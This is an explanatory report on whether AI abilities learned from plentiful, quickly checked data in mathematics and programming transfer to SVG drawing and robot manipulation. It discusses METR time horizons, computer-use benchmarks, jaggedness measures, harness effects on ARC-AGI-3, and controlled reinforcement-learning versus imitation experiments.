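# Do AI skills learned from abundant data and fast feedback carry over to robots and vector graphics?

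## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. Psychologists have looked for it in people for over a century, asking for example whether chess lessons improve a child's arithmetic, and the same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI). The leading AI models of late 2026 prove famous conjectures and finish programming projects that would take an engineer weeks, but they do much worse at some work that people find ordinary. Vector graphics and the control of physical robots are useful tests of transfer because they differ in how much they resemble mathematics and programming. Vector graphics are more similar, since they are pictures written as code. Robot control is less similar, since a robot that folds a towel has to cope with cloth and gravity in real time.

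The roboticist Hans Moravec described an older form of this puzzle in 1988. He observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. A common explanation of this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking took millions of years to evolve while abstract reasoning is recent, so the abilities that feel effortless to people may be the most intricate to rebuild.

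### How developers make a current model

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of these corrections, the model has learned a good deal about the subjects people write about, and about source code.

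Reinforcement learning comes next. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. A common version of the method then counts each right attempt as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, and adjusts the model's weights in proportion. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct solution, but it does have to succeed sometimes, and the score has to be reliable. When software computes the score, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program's tests, researchers call it a verifiable reward. Developers can provide millions of these rewards at little expense, which partly explains the fast progress in mathematics and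 programming.

OpenAI, in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of a flagship model, credits both stages of training, along with work on alignment. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, gives a more mundane account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He writes that labs have already used nearly all the open text on the web. A lab that wants its model to know a niche of medicine or finance now has to find or generate data for that niche, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. A lab that wants its model to operate a web browser may build many "RL gyms", simulated environments in which the model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. If Ng is right, some of the breadth of current models exists because developers trained a great many narrow skills one at a time, and a user cannot easily tell this from breadth that comes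 from skills carrying over to new tasks.

### The strongest domains in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library and tools certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers by different programmers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate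 check on university servers, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million declarations.

Few signals of success are as clear as this one. The checkers needed no taste or knowledge of number theory, and they finished before anyone had a complete human-readable account. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, dated 22 November, was still a working draft. AI is similarly strong on problems with a definite answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

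Programming has advanced similarly. Epoch AI, a research institute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models re-create existing programs. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% on the benchmark and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to the release, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

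METR also tracks a more general quantity, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than how long a model runs, and models usually finish much faster than people do. Until this autumn METR's tasks were too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays the main result from the news site The Information, which is that GPT-6 Astra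 can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The same update included tasks that no program can grade, and the models did worse on them. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to know how fast the models are improving. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index,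 on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard for an employee. METR calls this pattern "jagged" and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Near and far transfer

Uneven performance alone does not show that skills fail to carry over. Learning mathematics could help a model a lot in a field where it is still weak, or not at all in a field where it is strong. To judge whether a skill carries over, it helps to know how much the new task differs from the old one. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes an early theory that distinguished between near transfer, from one school task to a very similar one, and far transfer, from school subjects to life outside school. Kaminske's *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* treats the two as parts of one continuum, with near transfer involving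 new problems that resemble the old ones and far transfer involving new problems that do not.

A single scale of distance between tasks is probably too simple. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) blamed this simplification for a century of inconclusive argument over whether far transfer happens at all, since researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges". They proposed nine dimensions along which two tasks can differ. Some concern what a person carries over, such as a specific procedure or a general principle. Others concern the setting, including the field of knowledge, physical place, elapsed time and modality. Barnett and Ceci concluded that one overall figure for the strength of far transfer makes little sense. Their subject was human learning, and a few of the dimensions, such as physical place, mean little for a language model. But a task can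 still be far from programming in one respect and close to it in another.

### Drawing in code and moving a body

For an AI model, a modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, video or motor commands. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates, so a model can produce a picture without leaving the modality of text. On a canvas 100 units wide and 100 units high, this line draws a red disc:

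`<circle cx="30" cy="70" r="20" fill="red" />`

`cx` puts the disc's centre 30 units from the left edge, and `cy` puts it 70 units below the top edge, because SVG counts downward from the top. The radius `r` is 20, so the disc is 40 units across and reaches from 10 to 50 horizontally and from 50 to 90 vertically. If the disc is the back wheel of a bicycle, the front wheel needs the same `cy` and `r`, and a `cx` of perhaps 75 to leave room for the frame. With a `cy` of 60, the front wheel would hover 10 units above the road, but the code would still be valid. Whoever writes the file has to work out the picture from the numbers, which is part of why a popular informal test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, is harder than it sounds.

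An embodiment is a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and dynamics. A policy is a program or neural network that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. The same command can produce different motions in two embodiments, so a policy that works on a two-fingered gripper may be useless on a five-fingered hand. Some recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The table compares programming with SVG and with robot manipulation (handling objects). Its entries are rough judgements.

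| | Programming | Drawing in SVG | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Vast, from public code | Moderate: SVG files are common on the web, though few come with a careful description | Small: somebody has to operate a robot or record people at work |
| Cost and speed of a trial | Cheap; often seconds, with many trials in parallel | Very cheap; milliseconds to turn the code into an image | Expensive; seconds to minutes on a machine that can break things. Simulators are faster but imperfect |
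| Automatic checking | Easy where tests exist | Easy for valid code, harder for whether the picture looks right | Hard: a camera system or a person has to establish what happened |
| Need for real-time action | No | No | Yes, often with many corrections a second |

SVG is distant from programming in content, since the result depends on how things look and where they sit in space, but close in form, since the model writes text that a computer renders in milliseconds. The only serious obstacle to practice is scoring, because no simple test can decide whether a shape is a convincing pelican. Manipulation is distant on every row. A developer who wants a million attempts at picking up a mug needs either many robots or a simulator that models friction and contact accurately.

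### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that training builds a general ability that carries over to other tasks. A model might learn from hard problems to break a task into steps, notice mistakes and try another approach, and those habits would help almost anywhere. If this general-ability hypothesis is right, extra training in mathematics should improve drawing and robot control without practice at either, and both should improve as new general models come out. Mathematics scores reaching their maximum while drawing or robot control did not improve would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

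The local-competence hypothesis is that a model does well on tasks close to those its developers trained it on, and worse on tasks further away. Ng leans towards this view, observing that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to adopt some writing styles that many editors could manage, and that people generalise much further from far less text. If the hypothesis is right, drawing should improve when developers train models on drawings, and robots should improve with more robot data. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be almost no evidence of how well models can draw or control robots.

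According to the text-and-code hypothesis, ability spreads to whatever a model can write as text or code, but not to real-time physical control. If so, drawing should improve along with programming, even without drawing practice. A model controlling a robot should do well when it can write a plan or call a ready-made command such as "grasp the cup", and badly when it has to set the motion of each joint itself while the cup is slipping.

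Drawing can separate local competence from the other two hypotheses, but it cannot separate the general-ability hypothesis from the text-and-code hypothesis, because both imply that programming skill helps. Only direct robot control can separate those two. Mixtures are also possible, such as a general ability that is too weak to matter without practice on the target task.

### What would count as evidence

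The best evidence would come from a controlled experiment. Researchers would start with two copies of a model that both score 40 out of 100 at drawing, then train one only on mathematics and the other for equally long on unrelated text. If the first copy rises to 46 and the second to 41, about 5 points of the first copy's gain are transfer from mathematics. The comparison is needed because any further training can change a score slightly. Transfer can also be negative, if training on mathematics displaces something the model needs for drawing.

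If the first copy is also trained on a few thousand drawings, its score may rise further, but nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the mathematics. Direct training on the target task confounds the result. Commercial models usually have this problem, because companies rarely publish a full account of their training data. One example is the reliable use of simple websites, the other weakness Ng names. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 65.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement might come from reasoning ability spreading to a new kind of task, or equally from practice environments like the ones Ng describes, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

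Pretraining is another confound. MirrorCode uses open-source programs, and Epoch AI cautions that models have probably seen the original code, which could inflate the results. When Epoch AI screened for memorisation, it found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain all the results, but an unfamiliar task is still better evidence of transfer than a well-known one. The web also contains many SVG files and plenty of written advice on handling objects, so even a model with no special training in vector graphics or handling objects has seen relevant material in pretraining.

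With robots, it also matters which system controls the movement. Suppose a chat model tells a robot to fetch a mug, and a separate policy, trained on thousands of grasps, closes the fingers. This shows that the chat model can plan an errand, but the separate policy does the grasping. An experimenter would have to remove that policy to find out whether the chat model has any motor skill of its own.

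## Measuring the same models across many domains

A model that scores 60% on both a mathematics contest and a test of filling in web forms may not be equally good at both, because one test may be much harder than the other. The time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task on the same scale, which is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks in software, mathematics contests, science questions, video, computer use and self-driving.

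### From percentages to minutes

METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer:

`p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))`

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the model's time horizon. The term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which matters only on multiple-choice tests, and the slope β sets how sharply the success rate drops as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 100 minutes, β is 0.6 and c is 0. The model then succeeds on half of 100-minute tasks, 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

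Where METR had results for separate tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones, it could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For many benchmarks it had only an overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both. It then set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. It is less reliable where the true slope differs from 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it made progress look faster than it was.

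The formula only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. That figure means little because people can skip to the relevant part of a video, so its running time is a poor guide to how long a question takes them. METR left benchmarks like this out of its main analysis.

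### The results in 2025

The best models had similar horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions, at 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly one to two and a half minutes, but were growing about as fast. METR measured computer use with OSWorld, in which a model works from screenshots of a desktop, and WebArena, in which it reads the structure of web pages. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR doubted that this could explain the poor results on WebArena.

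Driving improved much more slowly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a separate method for driving because the average time between failures is already a meaningful measure of a driving system. The figure covers one company's specialised driving system, so it shows how fast one physical skill advanced, not how well a chat model would drive.

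METR did not measure any robot that handles objects. It listed RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, only as a possible future experiment, because METR lacked success rates for the individual tasks.

The human times are also rough estimates. For OSWorld, METR based them on the length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted upward because people completed only 72.36% of the tasks. For mathematics, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on some questions and estimated how long contestants should spend on others. METR treats each benchmark's result as noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern. It expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are easy to improve on with reinforcement learning.

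### A lag and a permanent gap

In early 2025, models had a horizon of about 100 minutes on software tasks and about 2 minutes on computer use, a factor of about 50. If both horizons doubled every four months, that ratio would stay the same, but computer use would reach 100 minutes after five or six doublings, or a little under two years. METR accordingly described computer use as about two years behind.

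If the gap were permanent, the horizon for computer use would level off, perhaps at 15 minutes, while the one for software kept rising. Driving was in between, improving by only about half each year, so its lag behind software grew.

Equal growth rates fit either a general ability that spreads to every domain or similar amounts of direct training in each.

### Computer use in late 2026

Models have now overtaken people on the short tasks that METR studied. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a revised version of the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. The same is not true of longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. To file an expense claim in one of them, the model must follow a tutorial, find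 the right amount on messy receipts, look for evidence in an email inbox and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original tests, completed 20.6% of these workflows but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. Models forgot stated constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and fixing their own mistakes. Inaccurate clicking was no longer the main problem.

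Scores have risen since then, but they are easy to misread. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work offline. For workflows completed in full, Steel.dev lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.25% for an agent from Simular AI, which co-authored the benchmark. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for the Claude run.

METR's formula can turn these percentages into approximate horizons if we treat every task as having the median length and set β to 0.6. Opus 4.8's 83.5% on the short tasks then gives a horizon of about 13 minutes, and its 20.6% on the long ones gives about 20 minutes, which is fairly close for such different tests. The later results of 28.25% and 41.7% give about 33 and 65 minutes. Meanwhile, the software horizon rose from about 100 minutes to about 40 hours. On this rough estimate, the computer-use horizon was still some 35 to 75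 times shorter than the software horizon, compared with 40 to 100 times in 2025, so the relative gap stayed nearly constant.

There are two reasons to be careful with this estimate. First, XLANG Lab and collaborators found that workflows people find easy often remained hard for models, so human time may predict difficulty less well for computer use than for software. Second, equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same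 is true of computer use, much of its growth since 2025 was in this easier range, and further doublings may come more slowly.

Some of the improvement may also come from direct practice, since OpenAI reports that it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Driving probably fell further behind. If Tesla's system kept improving at its 2025 rate, it improved less than twofold while the software horizon grew more than twentyfold.

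### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven a model's whole profile is across tasks. Their preprint, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, includes a small worked example. The first step is to choose a list of tasks, which could be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs people actually use AI for. A list of cognitive abilities is short and principled, but nobody has established that an AI model's success on a memory test predicts useful work. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but there may be thousands of them.

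The next step is to compare the model with people on each task:

`z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation`

A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as ±3 so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks. A model with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0, whether it is above or below the average person.

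In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. People averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so z was −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, or 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91. It did better on both tasks, and its performance was less uneven because it improved more on the visual puzzles.

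### Does the result depend on the tasks and the people?

J depends on which tests are included. If the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro contained nine mathematics tests with the same z-score and one visual test, J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90 although the model was unchanged. J also depends on which people the model is compared with. The human figures for AIME come from people who are good at mathematics, whereas those for ARC-AGI-1 come from a more ordinary group. Against average adults, the model's mathematics z-score would probably reach the cap of 3, and J would rise to about 2.0.

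Tests with a maximum score cause a further problem. The maximum on AIME is 15, so z cannot exceed 2.50 there, however good a model is at mathematics. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, which left almost no room for its mathematics score to improve. This ceiling may explain some of the smoothing in the example.

Time horizons are also sensitive to such choices. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

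These errors are too small to account for the weakness in computer use. If the human times were 2.3 times too long for software and 2.3 times too short for computer use, correcting them would still leave a 50-fold difference at more than ninefold. Smaller differences are less certain, and even the ranking of models changes with the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports for Epoch AI that GPT-6 Astra has a record score of 170 on the mathematics index but scores 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

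The more serious difficulty is that AI performs differently on benchmarks and in ordinary work, even within a single field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is about as large as the one between software and computer use. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that models did worse on messier ones. A task's messiness may therefore matter as much as its subject.

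### Worst-case scores as a lagging indicator

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that it is misleading to judge uneven models by what they still cannot do. By the time a very uneven model reaches human level at its weakest skill, its average and best skills will be far beyond human level. Anyone who waits for the worst scores to improve before taking AI seriously will therefore react late.

Computer use fits this argument. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, when models were still weak at long computer-use workflows. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is far longer than the 13 to 20 minutes the formula gives for a later model, Opus 4.8, at computer use.

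Coey's argument does not imply that every weak skill will catch up, or when. An agent's weakest skill can also largely determine whether it completes a task. Coey notes that one success is enough when the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, but that an agent carrying out a sequence of steps needs all of them to work. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 50% of the time at a tenth, it completes the sequence about 46% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect would raise this only to 50%. Similarly, a robot that plans perfectly but drops half the cups it picks up will fail in half its attempts to move a cup.

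### How a harness changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

A low score can also come from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and observations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying moves, and scores better by using fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8%, which looked like an extreme case of jaggedness because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

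OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a partial explanation. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as much output.

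The puzzle designers then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games that are not public. In their standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, retains its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
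|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting than at its highest setting in the standard harness. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The newer model is much better at these games, and the harness also makes a large difference.

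The right harness depends on what is being measured. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Morris and colleagues also distinguish between measuring a model alone and measuring the whole system around it. The choice of harness determines whether ARC-AGI-3 appears as a weakness or a strength in GPT-6 Astra's profile.

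GPT-6 Astra's way of playing is relevant to the text-and-code hypothesis. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules and its planned moves almost as a program would. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and, for one game, a model of moving guards. It used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it was learning the rules quickly as well as executing plans. Practice on similar games during training may have helped. The games also suit a language model because each frame arrives as text, the rules are fixed, and nothing happens until the player moves, whereas a robot holding a slipping cup has none of these advantages.

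## Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

Outsiders do not know everything that commercial models trained on, so they cannot tell from those models' scores whether skill at mathematics carried over to other tasks. Researchers can test this more directly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They train one on mathematics alone, then compare its scores from before and after that training on programming, science, conversation or pictures.

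### How a right answer changes the model

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Like the method described earlier, it compares each attempt at a problem with the average of its group. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

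In the earlier example, two of eight attempts earned a reward of 1 and the rest earned 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The training program raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages.

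Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to unusual results. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.38, and the failed one has −2.65.

All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets as much credit as a sound solution. Over thousands of problems this mostly averages out, because sound steps lead to right answers more often. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and penalises the model if its outputs drift too far from those of a reference copy. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 attempts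 at each.

### Problems that give no signal

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Every advantage is also 0 when all eight attempts succeed, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 6% chance.

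Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with an arithmetic card game in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave such long and rambling replies that the checker could not find an answer to reward, and every reinforcement learning run failed to improve the model. They had to train it on examples of well-formed answers before reinforcement learning could work.

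An unreliable checker causes a different problem. If it gave its two 1s to attempts at random, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58, but good and bad attempts would be equally likely to receive each one, so their effects would cancel out over many problems. A biased checker is worse. If it gives longer essays higher scores, the model will learn to write longer essays. For some tasks, such as giving strategic advice that takes years to prove right or wrong, no score is available in time to be useful.

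### The verifiability explanation

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, bases a general explanation of AI progress on the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, whereas finding out whether a new diet is healthy would take years. Wei's proposed "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have solutions whose quality everyone agrees on. Each check takes seconds, and many can run at once. The checks also track quality closely and can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

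People can make a task easier to check. Reading a program to decide whether it works is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, a computer can judge thousands of attempts. Wei also thinks fast checking explains why progress has been so much quicker in the digital world than the physical one.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He writes that to practise a task, an AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. On tasks that don't meet these conditions, it has to improve through imitation or through generalisation, about which Karpathy writes "fingers crossed". The explanation predicts where direct training will work, but leaves open how far the results will carry over to other tasks.

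Two related problems weaken the evidence for the law. Wei says that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he adds that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few cases that could contradict him. Karpathy raised the other problem in a review of 2025, quoted in hsu.cy (2025). Because benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction, labs can build training environments that closely resemble them, and a higher score may reflect only that.

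Karpathy (2026) added a second factor, whether "labs care", in a talk the next year (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Computers can referee chess perfectly and with little computation, yet GPT-3.5 played much worse than GPT-4. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining. Models also used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" until developers fixed the problem, even though the count is easy to check. Even within programming, Karpathy finds that models write bloated code and cannot simplify it well, probably because nothing in their training rewards elegance.

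An AI-written summary that Karpathy published with the talk puts this as a rough formula in which ability depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. The formula fits the examples better than verifiability alone, but it is harder to test. Outsiders can't observe how much attention a lab gave to a task, so they can explain almost any strength or weakness afterwards.

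Ng describes the same attention from the developers' side, where progress takes laboriously prepared data and purpose-built practice environments. He still expects piecemeal improvements, together with models' limited generalisation, to keep progress rapid. Controlled experiments can measure how much models generalise.

### Imitating solutions and finding them

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not become better at other tasks. Those models differed in size, data and training method, so the researchers then ran a controlled comparison, starting with about 47,000 mathematics examples and Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights.

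One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. Huan and colleagues had kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. Another copy learned by GRPO and had to find its own solutions, which were checked only on their final answers. The table gives both copies' scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
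|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two copies scored similarly on these mathematics tests, but reinforcement also raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it by 8. Imitation also badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, which reinforcement left intact.

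The planning test deserves less weight. Both copies gained more than 50 points on it, perhaps because they learned to answer in the required format. The average of the other scores, for programming, science and medicine, rises by 9.5 points after reinforcement and by 0.9 after imitation. Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. The index is 80% for reinforcement and 742% for a third copy, which imitated shorter solutions. The third copy's index is so high mainly because its mathematics score barely improved, so the raw scores are a better guide.

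Answer format can distort the results of this kind of experiment even when the test is also mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to theorems, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65%. Of those 52 points, 42 came with an initial imitation stage, which taught the model the answer template the test requires. Reinforcement learning added the other 10.

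Reinforcement may do less damage because it changes the model less. It adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model itself produced, whereas imitation pulls the model towards text from another source. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, reinforcement had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in the reply, compared with 158 after imitation. The model trained by imitation had picked up words from its mathematics training, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", that are not useful in an email.

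The choice of examples also matters, so these results do not prove that imitation always transfers badly. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples used for imitation to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. It also cites earlier work in which small models learned to reason better from a stronger model's solutions than from reinforcement learning.

### Changed rules and unfamiliar pictures

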